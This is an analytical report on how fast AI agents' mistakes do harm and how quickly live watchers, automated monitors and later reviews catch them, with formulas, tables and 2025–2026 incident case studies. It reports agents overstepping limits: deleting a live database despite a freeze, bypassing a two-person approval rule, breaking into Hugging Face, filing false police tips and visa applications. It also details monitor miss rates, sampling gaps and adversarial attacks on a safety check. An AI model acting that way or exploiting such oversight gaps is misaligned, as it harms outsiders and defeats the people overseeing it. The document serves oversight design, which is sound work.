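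The published cases are also a poor sample, because obvious and immediate harm is more likely to be reported. Of the 72 incidents with real-world harm that Wang, Alam and colleagues examined, 32 involved lost data and 10 disclosed data. A deletion has an obvious victim and an exact time, and the agent's apology attracts press coverage. An accountant who finds a wrong figure eight months later may correct it without asking whether a colleague or an agent entered it.

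This can make fast harm look much more common than it is. Suppose agents make 100 harmful mistakes, 20 that do damage at once and 80 that do it slowly. If half of the fast ones become public but only one in fifty of the slow ones, the public record will contain 10 fast cases and, on average, 1.6 slow ones. About 86% of the publicly known mistakes would then be fast, although fast mistakes make up only 20% of the total.

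Some documented cases are slow. Bajaj classed 53% of 36 publicly documented AI failures as silent, meaning people found them only through an audit, a complaint or a manual check, usually weeks or months later. The sample is small, covers all kinds of AI systems and reflects one author's choice of cases, so we can infer little about agents from the percentage.

Mistakes that do no harm are even less likely to become public. Kumar and colleagues list 92 failures without an attacker, and 87 of them harmed somebody, but that 95% isn't a reliable estimate of how often agents' mistakes cause harm. They warn that their counts depend on who publishes, and that controls that work seldom make the news. They also disclose that their employer sells security products for agents.

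Even the known incidents are not all in one database. Wang, Zhu and colleagues compared two large databases and found 20 incidents with "agent" in the title in one and 16 in the other. Only six were in both, so the two databases hold 30 different incidents. If they collected cases independently, we could estimate the total at about 53 (20 × 16 ÷ 6). The real total is probably higher, because famous cases are more likely to be in both. The estimate also excludes incidents that nobody published.

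The details are often wrong too. Wang, Alam and colleagues checked 253 incident records against the most detailed source they could open. They corrected 76, usually because a number, date or model name was wrong, and found that the sources contradicted two records, including the one about the Swedish television season. A wrong date matters little in a list of incidents, but it can make a delay of hours look like one of days.

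Incident records may also preserve an early account of what happened. *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), from the OECD's incident monitor, summarises the case as a 30-hour outage with "significant data loss". In Crane's post, though, he had waited 30 hours for an answer about recovery. The entry in the AI Incident Database's *Railway API* does mention that Railway helped to recover the data. A researcher who used only the OECD's summary could easily record the loss as permanent.

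Harm to outsiders is especially easy to miss. Wang, Zhu and colleagues describe a 2025 incident in which Amazon's agent Kiro was fixing a bug with an engineer's elevated access. It bypassed a rule that two people must approve such changes and took one of Amazon's cloud services offline in mainland China for about thirteen hours, cutting off people who had never used the agent.

An outage of that size is noticed, but a false record in somebody else's files may not be. The Insider's *ИИ-агент удалил смонтированный сезон шведского реалити-шоу The Challenge* mentions an Anthropic report on unintended actions by the company's own models. One model sent the police a false tip about a murder, and agents submitted 20 false visa applications through a US government website. The time to harm in such cases might be the time an official takes to act on the false information, and the agent's owner may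 never find out.

### Estimating a lower bound from permissions

An owner can learn more from what the agent can do, which someone can check before anything goes wrong. Wang, Zhu and colleagues conclude that what people can stop or undo depends on how they deploy an agent as well as on the underlying model.

An experiment by Wang, Alam and colleagues illustrates this. It recreated, with artificial data, a July 2025 incident in which an agent made by Replit deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives, although the user had ordered a freeze on changes (Fortune, 2025). The researchers asked current models to fix a bug. In one version, the project's tests ran on the live database and erased it. In the other, they ran on a temporary database. The models erased the live records in about half of the runs in the first version and in none of the 15 runs in the second. Running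 the tests was an ordinary step in both, but when they ran on the live database, the time to harm was practically zero.

To find the shortest plausible time to harm, the owner can go through the agent's permissions:

1. List every action the agent can take with the credentials it can reach, including those in files it can read.
2. For each action, estimate how soon a mistake could do more damage than the owner accepts, assuming it happens at the worst likely moment.
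3. Work out the *recovery window*, the period in which somebody can still undo the action at acceptable cost. This is zero if the information has left the owner's systems, or if the agent can also delete the backup and no other copy exists.
4. Take the shorter of these two times.

lower bound on time to harm = the smaller of (time to unacceptable damage, recovery window)

The recovery window often depends on the backup schedule. Railway keeps daily backups for 6 days, weekly ones for 27 and monthly ones for 89, according to its *Backups* page. If an agent corrupts records just before the next daily backup, the last clean daily backup is a day old and will be deleted in five days. In general, the shortest recovery window is the time the host keeps a backup minus the time between backups.

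| Schedule | Backups kept for | Shortest recovery window |
|---|---|---|
| Daily | 6 days | 5 days |
| Weekly | 27 days | 20 days |
| Monthly | 89 days | 59 days |

The longer recovery windows rely on older backups. A clean monthly backup may be 30 days older than the mistake, so restoring it loses a month of good work from before the mistake, plus everything since. If a company can't accept that loss, the monthly backup doesn't really extend its recovery window.

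Suppose a company's agent can take the five actions below, and daily backups are out of its reach.

| Action | Time to unacceptable damage | Recovery window | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email a customer | Seconds | None | Practically zero |
| Delete the live database | 5 minutes | 5 days | 5 minutes |
| Change a price on the website | 2 hours | 5 days | 2 hours |
| Edit code for Friday's release | 3 days | 5 days | 3 days |
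| Edit old customer records | 10 days | 5 days | 5 days |

The backup doesn't change the time limit for the database, because a mistake there harms customers long before the recovery window closes. For the old records, the recovery window sets the limit. Nobody needs them for ten days, but the last clean copy may be gone after five days, and staff would then have to correct the records by hand.

The bound for the agent as a whole is practically zero because it can send emails. If the company took away the permissions to send emails and delete the database, the bound for the agent's remaining actions would be two hours. If correcting a price takes half an hour, somebody would have to notice a wrong price within an hour and a half.

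The company also has to know how long a repair takes. Railway advises its customers to regularly practise restoring a backup into a spare database, to confirm that the backup works and to time the process. If restoring the old customer records takes a day, the company has four days to detect the mistake, but it has no recovery window if the practice run fails.

The estimate of time to harm depends on an accurate list of permissions. Before the deletion, Crane would have listed the token as able to add and remove web domains, and so would have estimated far too long a time to harm. The owner therefore has to find out what a credential allows, whatever its intended purpose. The list also shouldn't treat instructions as limits, because an agent may not follow them. Replit's agent was under a freeze on changes, and PocketOS had given its agent explicit safety rules.

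The lower bound also has to account for harm to people outside the company, which may come first. If an agent sets a price too high, the company may overcharge its first customer within a minute but lose no money itself for a week.

For damage that occurs only when something is needed, the lower bound on the time to harm is almost always zero, so the owner has to estimate how often the need arises, as with hidden failures. For other kinds of damage, the owner can replace the cautious bound with better figures over time by recording when the agent made each mistake, when the damage began and when somebody reversed it. These records will still leave out mistakes that nobody has found.

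## How quickly does live watching catch a mistake?

A company that has an hour and a half to notice a wrong price can probably meet that deadline by having somebody watch the agent. If it has only five minutes, it needs to know how long a watcher really takes. (Some actions, like the command that deleted PocketOS's database, do their damage before any watcher could react.)

### Noticing, understanding, deciding and stopping

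A watcher has to notice that something looks odd, work out whether it is a mistake, decide what to do and then stop the agent. Suppose an agent is copying customer records into a new system at two records a second and starts putting phone numbers in the postcode field. The watcher is reading an email and looks up after 40 seconds. They spend 90 seconds opening a few records to confirm the problem, then 30 seconds considering whether a half-finished transfer would be worse than a wrong one. Pressing the stop button takes 5 seconds, and the agent needs another 15 to finish its current batch. By then three minutes have passed since the first error, and the agent has copied 360 records incorrectly.

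| Part of the delay | Seconds | Records spoiled meanwhile |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing | 40 | 80 |
| Understanding | 90 | 180 |
| Deciding | 30 | 60 |
| Stopping | 20 | 40 |
| Total | 180 | 360 |

The time to detect consists of noticing and understanding. The time to respond includes deciding, stopping, and repairing the 360 records. A better stop button could save at most 20 seconds, while a screen that showed the old and new records side by side might cut the 90 seconds to 15 and spare 150 records.

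Passi and Singh find that the builders of the agents they observed put more effort into letting users intervene than into helping them understand what the agents are doing. Passi and Singh think this is partly because a confirmation prompt is easier to build than a usable account of an agent's work.

Even when a watcher catches a mistake, the attempt to stop the agent can fail. In *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, Wang and colleagues looked at incidents in which users tried to intervene and couldn't. With less autonomous agents, the most common reason was that the agent received the user's objection but carried on or did something worse. When time is short, cutting off the agent's access is therefore safer than typing "stop" into the chat.

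### How attention fades

During the Second World War, British airmen over the Bay of Biscay watched radar screens for German submarines. According to the National Academies' *Vigilance and Target Detection*, they missed more and more signals as a watch went on, even though they were extensively trained and had an obvious motive to do well. The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to study the problem.

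Mackworth had people watch a pointer that moved round a blank dial, one step every second. Twelve times in 20 minutes it skipped a step, and the watcher had to report the skip. Shalev, in *Mackworth's clock is still ticking*, describes performance declining drastically after the first half hour and staying low for the rest of the session. The National Academies put the initial drop in accuracy at about 10 percent, followed by a more gradual decline over the two-hour session. In later experiments with other tasks, at least half of the eventual loss came within the first 15 minutes.

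A half-hour break restored performance completely. Telling people that an aircraft was entering a danger zone and to expect more signals made no difference. In another version, people watched the clock while waiting for a telephone call. They did worse overall, but improved sharply when the call came and a voice encouraged them to try harder. Breaks and interruptions therefore seem to help more than reminders of how important the job is. To have a rested person watching all day, a company would need at least two people taking turns, which could double the cost unless the one off duty can do other work.

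Watchers also become slower over time. In a study for the FAA, the US aviation regulator, 52 people watched a display resembling an automated air traffic control screen for two hours. It always showed 16 targets, and ten times each half hour the letters or numbers beside one of them changed in a way the watcher had to report. People took significantly longer to notice these changes as the session went on.

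The National Academies report that people detect fewer signals, and detect them more slowly, when the signals are rare, when harmless events come quickly and when the timing is irregular. Agents' logs can have these features, since an agent may run hundreds of harmless commands at an uneven pace between two mistakes. But the experiments behind this finding used simple signals such as brighter flashes, so we can't infer from them how much accuracy a person loses while reading commands.

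The decline often comes more from a growing reluctance to report signals than from failing eyesight or alertness. In many experiments, people could still tell signals from other events, and they may have become reluctant because they had learned how rare signals were. A company could counter this by telling watchers to pause the agent on a slight suspicion, though this would cause more needless pauses. It could also train them on runs with many planted mistakes. In several studies, people who had practised with frequent signals did better afterwards, even when signals became rare.

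### Why drivers react within seconds

Researchers have measured human reactions to a failing machine most thoroughly in automated cars. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies with 4,556 participants. Take-over time runs from an alert, or from a critical event on the road, until the driver brakes, steers or presses a button. The studies reported 520 average times for different groups and conditions. These averages ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with a mean of 2.72 seconds.

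The slowest average came from an experiment that gave drivers a 60-second countdown, so it partly shows that people take their time when they can. In urgent situations the mean was 2.25 seconds, compared with 3.95 in situations with little urgency. Comparisons within the same study give a better idea of what causes delay:

| Comparison | Change in average take-over time |
|---|---|
| Holding a device such as a phone | 1.33 seconds slower |
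| Eyes closed beforehand | 1.19 seconds slower |
| Second take-over instead of the first | 1.00 second faster |
| An alert instead of none | 0.58 seconds faster |
| A sound instead of only a visual alert | 1.41 seconds faster |

The figures for closed eyes and for sound come from five or fewer studies each. A later review of 51 studies, *Systematic review and meta-analysis of take-over time from automated driving*, links alerts to a much larger reduction of 64.7%. The size of the benefit is therefore uncertain, but both reviews suggest that someone watching an agent will react sooner with an alert than without one. Rehearsing a stop beforehand would probably help too.

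Almost all of the studies used driving simulators, and only five used a real car. *Transition from automated to manual driving* (Martens and Zhang, 2020) adds that individual drivers could take much longer than the averages, and that collisions come from these outliers. The analysis measured how soon drivers took over, but not how well they then drove.

People watching an agent may take longer than three seconds to stop it. In most of the experiments, drivers got an alert when they needed to act, so they had little to notice on their own. An agent's mistake usually comes without an alert. Drivers also know what they are looking at and have only a few practised responses to choose from. Someone who sees an agent delete a folder may have to find out what was in it before knowing whether anything is wrong.

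Some mistakes take longer to recognize than others. In the biology laboratory that Passi and Singh visited, one task was to label the moments when a walking fly's leg was on the ground or in the air. The lead researcher first checked a plot of the left and right front legs, which should move in opposite directions. If they don't, he can see at a glance that something is wrong. But two of the programming languages an agent may use number their data differently, one starting from zero and the other from one. An agent that overlooks this can attach every label to the wrong video frame. The plot will still look plausible, so someone watching it might never catch the error.

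### How people supervise agents in practice

As mentioned earlier, experienced users of Claude Code approve fewer steps but interrupt more often. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that people with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, this had risen to more than 40%. Newer users interrupted the agent in 5% of turns and experienced users in about 9%. A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted.

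Anthropic sees this as a change of strategy, from approving each step to stepping in when something goes wrong, and as a sign that experienced users monitor actively. That may be right, but The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* points out that even experienced users leave more than 90% of turns alone. Many interruptions have nothing to do with mistakes. Users supplied missing technical context or corrections in about 32% of interruptions, and stepped in because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much in 17%. Others had got enough help or wanted to do the next step themselves. If experienced users interrupt for the same reasons as everyone else, they do so to correct or inform the agent in about 3 turns out of 100. The study didn't count mistakes, so we can't tell how many they missed.

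Half of all turns last less than about 45 seconds, which limits the benefit of constant watching. If a mistake is equally likely at any point in a 45-second turn, a user who looks only at the end sees it about 22 seconds after it happens, on average. But in early January 2026, one turn in a thousand lasted more than 45 minutes, and in a turn that long the average delay would be over 22 minutes.

People also supervise hard tasks less closely than easy ones. Among customers who connect their own software to Anthropic's models, people were involved in some way in 87% of the actions in the simplest tasks but only 67% in complex ones. The agent makes up for some of this by stopping to ask questions. Claude Code asks more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and more often than users interrupt it. A question removes the delay in noticing a problem, but only where the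 agent treats something as doubtful, and the agent at PocketOS deleted the database without asking anyone.

These figures describe habits. To find out whether people recognise an agent's errors, researchers have to plant some. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people completed programming tasks with an agent that sometimes produced correct work, sometimes failed visibly and sometimes silently introduced a defect. The researchers recorded where participants looked, what they did and how confident they felt. Participants who missed the silent defects were often highly confident. Some ran only generic checks that couldn't reveal the defect, and others saw evidence of it but misinterpreted it, so watching more closely would not have helped them.

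Before making auto mode the default in Claude Code, Anthropic tested a narrower skill: rejecting a dangerous command when asked to approve it. It hired 1,053 testers for a programming study without telling them what it was measuring. At some point in each session, the usual permission request showed a clearly dangerous command, and the testers rejected it 13.6% of the time. The rejection rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. Auto mode's automatic check blocked 89% of the same commands.

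The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a real user, and Anthropic was making the case for its own product. But the gap is large. The automatic check blocked 800 commands that the testers let through and missed 6 that they caught. Requiring both to approve each command would have blocked 89.6%, barely more than the check alone. People may do better when there is more to think about. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual requests, although they may reject many plans because they want something different.

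Both experiments show how often people miss a mistake, but figures for how long they take to notice one are hard to find. Dhanorkar and colleagues say research is only beginning to explore how people oversee AI systems in real settings. A company could measure the delay by planting harmless mistakes at random times and recording when somebody stops the agent. As with dwell time, the average will be too low if it leaves out the mistakes nobody noticed.

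### One watcher for eight agents

Many people run several agents at once. Suppose one person looks after eight agents and spends three minutes with each before moving on. A full round takes 24 minutes. A mistake made at a random moment waits up to 24 minutes for the start of the next visit to that agent, and about 12 on average:

average wait = number of agents × length of a visit ÷ 2

(If the watcher also immediately catches mistakes made during a visit, the average falls to about 9 minutes.) The person watches all day, but each agent gets a short review every 24 minutes, so we can use the earlier formula for later review. If mistakes take an hour on average to do harm, with the same exponential distribution as before, the watcher visits before the harm happens 82% of the time. If they take ten minutes on average, that falls to 38%.

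Shorter visits would reduce the wait, but the watcher also has to catch up on what happened since the last visit. If each agent writes 100 words of log a minute, 2,400 words have accumulated by the time the watcher returns. At 240 words a minute, the watcher can read 720 of them, or 30%, in a three-minute visit. Longer visits wouldn't let the watcher read a larger share, because the eight agents together write 800 words a minute. One person can read everything from only two such agents, however the visits are arranged.

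In experiments with several displays, people could not reliably watch everything at once, but results differed on whether their performance declined over time. The National Academies describe one experiment in which people watched three displays at once and their performance declined from the first signal. In others, with 6 to 36 sources of signals, performance declined little or not at all over several hours, but people still missed many signals.

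The watcher can visit some agents more often than others. If one of the eight can change prices on a live website, the watcher could return to it after every visit to another agent. That agent would then get a visit every 6 minutes and the other seven every 42. The average wait would fall to 3 minutes for the agent with the website and rise to 21 for the others, which is a good trade-off if the others only draft documents.

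### Programs that watch agents

A program can watch eight agents as easily as one, and it doesn't get bored. Partnership on AI recommends real-time failure detection, in which a program tracks an agent's behaviour as it unfolds, flags anything unusual, and either halts the agent or alerts a person. It argues that an agent's failures do harm through its actions, so a critical point to intervene is while it is acting. It also argues that experience in safety-critical industries shows that detecting failures can reduce harm. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* adds that testing an agent before release can't replace supervision while it runs, because nobody can list every sequence of actions it might take.

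Programs can react much faster than people. *Don't Sleep, Keep Watch* (2026) describes NightWatch, a program that monitors the screen while an agent works out its next step. In a colour-matching game, the agent chose a cyan square, but the squares moved during the 5.8 seconds it needed to produce the click. NightWatch discarded the click, which would have landed on orange. This shows that software can block an action after an agent has chosen it. However, NightWatch was designed to keep the agent's view of the screen up to date, and recognising a changed screen is much easier than recognising a bad decision.

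Some mistakes only become visible over several actions. For example, an agent might refund the same customer $40 every minute because it never records the refund as done. Each refund looks normal on its own. A monitor that raises an alarm at the tenth refund to one customer does so nine minutes after the first, when the agent has paid out $400. A faster computer wouldn't shorten that delay. A lower limit would, but it would also flag more customers who are owed several refunds. Partnership on AI therefore recommends several layers of controls, which check actions before they run, while they run and across many steps.

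A monitor's miss rate depends on what it has to recognise. Auto mode's check missed 11% of the dangerous commands in the test with paid testers. In a separate trial, Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, attacked the check with artificial examples designed to get past it. The check missed 12% of these at first and 7% after Anthropic improved it. Anthropic warns that the 7% doesn't apply to ordinary use. Miss rates for clearly dangerous commands also don't show much about how often a monitor would miss subtler mistakes, such as a phone number in the postcode field.

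False alarms matter as much as misses, and companies publish less about them. At Gusto, one of Anthropic's customers, auto mode blocked at least one action in about 10% of sessions. Anthropic presents this as evidence that the check works, but doesn't say how many of the blocked actions were harmful.

### When almost every alarm is false

Suppose an agent performs 1,000 actions an hour and one in 10,000 is a mistake. A monitor recognises 90% of mistakes and wrongly flags 1% of correct actions. This sounds like a good monitor, but most of its alarms will be false:

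1. In ten hours the agent performs 10,000 actions, of which one on average is a mistake.
2. The monitor catches 90% of mistakes, so it raises 0.9 real alarms on average in that time.
3. It also flags 1% of the 9,999 correct actions, which makes about 100 false alarms.
4. Real alarms are therefore 0.9 out of 100.9, or about one in a hundred.

If *p* is the share of actions that are mistakes, *d* the share of mistakes the monitor detects and *f* the share of correct actions it flags, then:

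share of alarms that are real = pd ÷ (pd + (1 − p)f)

Because correct actions are so much more common than mistakes, a lower false-alarm rate helps far more than better detection.

| Monitor | False alarms in ten hours | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|
| Detects 90%, wrongly flags 1% | 100 | 0.9% |
| Detects 100%, wrongly flags 1% | 100 | 1.0% |
| Detects 90%, wrongly flags 0.1% | 10 | 8% |
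| Detects 90%, wrongly flags 0.01% | 1 | 47% |

A slower, more careful program can reduce false alarms by examining every alarm before a person sees it. If it confirms 90% of the real alarms and only 5% of the false ones, five false alarms remain in ten hours and about 14% of alarms are real. But the two programs together miss 19% of mistakes, compared with 10% for the first program alone. The calculation assumes that whatever causes errors in the first program doesn't also cause them in the second.

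Frequent alarms may teach people to dismiss them. In the first row of the table, someone who dismisses every alarm without reading it is right 99 times out of 100. Partnership on AI acknowledges that a poorly calibrated monitor may overwhelm its users. At ten alarms an hour, a reviewer sees 50 in five hours. In the experiment with paid testers, the testers recognised only 5% of real problems after 50 requests. If a reviewer does no better, only 4.5% of mistakes will be stopped, even with a monitor that flags 90% of them. The real figure could be much higher, because an alarm may get more attention than a routine request for permission, but it would have to rise a great deal to come close to 90%.

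The company can avoid relying on the reviewer by letting the monitor stop the action automatically. Whether this is worthwhile depends on what an unnecessary stop costs. Stopping a payment for a minute may cost almost nothing, while halting a transfer of records halfway may leave both systems unusable. If each unnecessary stop wastes $2 of work, the monitor wastes about $200 for every mistake the agent makes and prevents 90% of the damage, so it saves money if a mistake costs more than about $222.

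Auto mode combines the two approaches. When it blocks an action, the agent usually looks for a safer way to continue or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval. Most false alarms therefore make the agent try another way without taking up anyone's attention.

The company can also reserve human attention for irreversible actions. Anthropic estimates that these make up only 0.8% of the actions agents take through its public service. The agent in this example would take 8 of them an hour, so a monitor that wrongly flags 1% of them would raise a false alarm about once every twelve and a half hours. If mistakes are no more common among these actions than among the rest, only about one alarm in a hundred will still be real. But a reviewer who sees one alarm every working day or two has time to investigate it properly.

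## How quickly does later review catch a mistake?

Reviewers have time to find some mistakes after the agent has finished. Suppose a bookkeeping agent pays a supplier twice at ten in the morning. At noon a program scans the agent's log and flags the second payment. An accountant opens the flag at nine the next morning and gets the money back two days later. The process takes 71 hours, and a program that flagged the payment instantly would save at most two hours.

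Pistillo and colleagues at Apollo Research want AI companies to report three delays: from action to flag, from flag to review, and from review to remedy. They call the total *time-to-review-and-patch*. If a person has to confirm that a flagged action was a mistake, the first two delays make up the time to detect and the third is the time to respond.

### Where the time went in five cases

Companies have published enough dates to divide a few incidents from 2026 in this way.

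| Case | Action to flag | Flag to review | Review to remedy | Longest delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI training run, September | 15 minutes | 3 minutes | 2.5 hours | Review to remedy |
| OpenAI internal service, 26 June to 5 July | 1 day | Same day | 8 days | Review to remedy |
| Attack on Hugging Face, 11 to 20 July | 8 days | 0–1 days | 0–1 days | Action to flag |
| Anthropic evaluation, April | About 3 months | – | – | Action to flag |
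| Anthropic evaluation, January | About 7 months | – | – | Action to flag |

(No monitor flagged the two Anthropic cases, so the first delay runs until the company found them in a search.)

The September figures come from OpenAI's own account, which Pistillo and colleagues quote. A person was looking at the problem 18 minutes after it began, but the run continued for another two and a half hours, 89% of the total time. An instant flag would have saved about a quarter of an hour.

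Detection came too late in the attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI, agents it was testing broke into Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on 19 July and began containing it the next day. By then the intrusion had been over for a week, and Hugging Face had already disclosed it publicly. A faster response on 19 July could not have prevented the break-in. But the agents had first reached the internet on 8 July, so an alert that day would have given OpenAI three days to stop them.

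OpenAI also had an earlier warning. Agents in a test began misusing one of its internal services on 26 June, and a monitoring tool raised an alert the next day. Staff traced the activity to the test, but the people on call advised that it didn't need to be stopped. The agents continued until the service failed late on 4 July. OpenAI took it offline on 5 July, after a second alert that day. The eight days between the first alert and the shutdown count as the third delay. The repair itself was quick, and most of the delay arose because the first reviewers judged the problem harmless. OpenAI acknowledges that some early signs could have prompted a faster response.

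In Anthropic's cases, the evidence was in transcripts, the records of what its models wrote and did, that nobody had read. According to a letter from the office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US House of Representatives, the earliest incident that Anthropic had then disclosed happened in April 2026. It went unnoticed for about three months. Anthropic began to review its transcripts on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack. Casar's office complains in the letter that nothing in Anthropic's answers suggests its own systems would ever have caught the incidents. Anthropic later explained that its first search had missed a set of transcripts. When it found them in August, it discovered another incident, which dated from January.

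Five cases from two companies are too few to show which delay is usually the longest. They do show that, even within one company, most of the delay can occur at different points in different cases, so an average "time to detect" would be a poor guide to what the company should fix.

### How much of the work people read

Pistillo and colleagues report that a monitoring program at OpenAI reads an agent's whole conversation within about 30 minutes of its end. That is fast for a short task, but if an agent works for four hours and makes its mistake in the first ten minutes, the flag can come 4 hours and 20 minutes after the mistake. Staff then have 30 minutes to dismiss the flag as a false alarm or pause the agent. The September run took five times as long as this target, if the same target applied to it.

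Anthropic's monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts a week, and people read about 50 of them, or one in 2,000. The monitors flag one or two of every thousand transcripts, so the company's most-used internal platform must produce 50 to 100 million a week. People therefore read about one in every one to two million transcripts.

Anthropic says these reviews almost always happen within a week of the transcript, and within a few days when a model is new. Those figures cover only the 50 transcripts that a person reads. Software screens out the other 99,950 flagged transcripts. If it screens one out by mistake, the figures omit that mistake, just as dwell times omit undiscovered intruders.

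Some work never reaches a monitor. According to a security blogger's commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company's programs check a quarter of the consequential actions by common coding agents, but only 0.2% of most other internal traffic in which models use tools. It also reports that the incidents behind Anthropic's higher risk rating all happened in the traffic sampled at 0.2%.

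At that rate, a single mistake has a one in 500 chance of being in the sample. If an agent repeats the mistake in many transcripts, the chance that at least one of them is in the sample grows:

chance of sampling the mistake = 1 − (1 − sampling rate)ⁿ

This chance passes 50% only once 347 transcripts contain the same mistake. Sampling therefore works for small mistakes that an agent makes repeatedly, such as a wrong price in a ledger, but it is almost useless for catching a single deletion.

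When neither a monitor nor a reviewer notices a mistake, the damage may reveal it. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* describes an agent outside the monitored part of Anthropic's systems that deleted a large number of jobs on a computing cluster. Staff found out because the jobs were gone. Detection also depends partly on when someone happens to check. A news report on Webull, a trading platform, describes Claude agents that refused parts of a task, which the people running them noticed only at a manual review three days later.

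*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes that outside evaluators working inside AI companies check whether flagged work reaches the right reviewers quickly enough to prevent harm, and how many flags are discarded on the way.

### When a review misses the mistake

Daily reviews can take more than a day to catch a mistake, because the reviewer may miss it the first time. Suppose each review has a chance *q* of catching the mistake, whatever happened at earlier reviews, and reviews are *T* days apart.

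1. The mistake happens at a random moment, so the first review comes after *T*/2 days on average.
2. It takes 1/*q* reviews on average to catch the mistake, so on average 1/*q* − 1 of them fail.
3. Each failed review adds another *T* days.

Adding these together gives:

mean time to detect = T/2 + T(1/q − 1) = T(1/q − 1/2)

Daily reviews that each have a 50% chance of catching a mistake take 1.5 days on average to catch it. If every review were certain to catch it, the average would be half a day.

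| Chance of catching the mistake at each daily review | Mean time to detect |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0.5 days |
| 80% | 0.75 days |
| 50% | 1.5 days |
| 20% | 4.5 days |
| 10% | 9.5 days |

A company whose reviewer has a 50% chance of catching a mistake at each daily review could halve the delay to 0.75 days by reviewing twice a day, but this doubles the work. One review a day would achieve the same delay if the reviewer caught 80% of mistakes. Better tools for the reviewer, such as a list of every payment that differs from the supplier's usual amount, may be cheaper than a second review.

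Like the formula for maintenance inspections, this one assumes that each review has an independent chance of catching a mistake. But a reviewer might always recognise a wrong amount and never a wrong currency. If an agent makes the two mistakes equally often, the first review catches half of all mistakes, so *q* appears to be 50%. Five independent reviews at that rate would catch 97%. Here, later reviews catch nothing more, and the payments in the wrong currency stay in the books until a supplier complains.

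Real reviewers probably fall between these extremes. If half the mistakes have a 90% chance of being caught at each review and the other half have a 10% chance, the average chance at the first review is again 50%. But the easy mistakes take an average of 0.6 days to catch and the hard ones 9.5, so the overall mean is about 5 days instead of 1.5.

The evidence a reviewer sees can also change. The OpenAI staff who looked at the June alert let the test continue, while those who looked on 5 July found much clearer evidence, partly because the service had broken down by then. The second review succeeded because the damage had grown, so *q* improved only after more harm had been done.

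### Planting mistakes to measure the miss rate

Hardly anyone has measured how well human reviewers at AI companies find mistakes in agents' work. Pistillo and colleagues report that Anthropic has not extensively evaluated its human review or the automatic summaries that precede it, and that OpenAI lists reliability standards for human reviewers as future work. The experiments with programmers and paid testers described earlier give some idea of how much people miss, but the participants worked alongside an agent rather than reading its records afterwards.

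The summaries could also mislead reviewers, who start from another model's account of what happened. Pistillo and colleagues cite a trial in which an AI agent had secret instructions to favour one option, and people chose that option 86% of the time. The figure alone doesn't show how many would have chosen it anyway, and making a choice is a different task from looking for a mistake. But the result is still a reason to give reviewers the original records along with the summary.

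There is slightly more evidence about models as reviewers. After the January incident came to light, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts. A first scan for signs of internet access picked out 9.2 million (1.9%), which Claude then examined. The search found all four known incidents again. This is encouraging but weak evidence of a high detection rate, because a search that caught only half of all incidents would still find all four about once in 16 tries. Anthropic also knew what these incidents looked like when it designed the search.

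A company can get a better estimate by planting mistakes and counting how many are caught. US regulators already require this in other fields. Pistillo and colleagues cite airport security, where images of fictitious weapons appear on the screeners' X-ray displays. Medical laboratories likewise have to test samples whose results the examiner knows and the laboratory doesn't. For AI agents, Pistillo and colleagues propose planting flaws across all of the agents' activity and measuring the share that both the monitors and the human reviewers miss. Apollo Research has tested two companies' monitors in a similar way, but nobody has published such a test of the human reviewers behind them.

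It matters where the mistakes go. Suppose a company plants 100 harmless mistakes at random places in its agents' work.

| Stage | Mistakes that get through to the next stage |
|---|---|
| Planted | 100 |
| In work that the monitor covers | 80 |
| Flagged by the monitor | 60 |
| Recognised by the reviewer | 45 |

The miss rate is 55%. Of the 100 planted mistakes, 20 fell in gaps in coverage, the monitor missed another 20 and the reviewer missed 15. If the company had planted mistakes only among the flagged items, it would have seen the reviewer recognise 75% and might have been satisfied. With a sample of this size, the estimated miss rate is accurate to within about ten percentage points.

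The same test can be used to estimate how many real mistakes nobody has found. If reviewers recognised 45% of the planted mistakes and found nine real ones in the same period, the agents probably made about 20 real mistakes (9 ÷ 0.45), of which about 11 are still undetected. This works only if the planted mistakes are about as hard to spot as the real ones. People who invent mistakes tend to think of obvious ones, so the company could instead copy mistakes its agents have made before, changing only the names and amounts.

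The company can also test whether repeated reviews help by leaving the missed mistakes in place for a second review. If every review has the same chance of catching each remaining mistake, the second should catch half of them. In the example with easy and hard mistakes, it would catch only 18%. A result that low means the company needs a different reviewer or a different method.

The company can also plant mistakes to measure how long each of the three delays lasts, without waiting for an accident. As Pistillo and colleagues point out, the measured delays will probably be somewhat shorter than the real ones, because both people and models behave differently when they suspect a test. Somebody also has to keep a list of the planted mistakes and remove them afterwards, so that the test doesn't cause harm itself.

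### Queues and surges

A flag that arrives while the reviewer is busy has to wait. How long depends on how close the reviewer is to full capacity. In the simplest model, flags arrive at random, reviews vary randomly in length, and the team handles the flags one at a time in order. The mean time from a flag's arrival to the end of its review is then:

mean time in the queue = 1 ÷ (capacity per week − arrivals per week)

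If reviewers can handle 50 flags a week and 45 arrive, the average time from flag to completed review is 1.4 days. With four more flags a week, that average rises to a week.

| Flags a week | Mean time | One flag in 20 takes longer than |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.3 days | 0.8 days |
| 40 | 0.7 days | 2.1 days |
| 45 | 1.4 days | 4.2 days |
| 49 | 7 days | 21 days |

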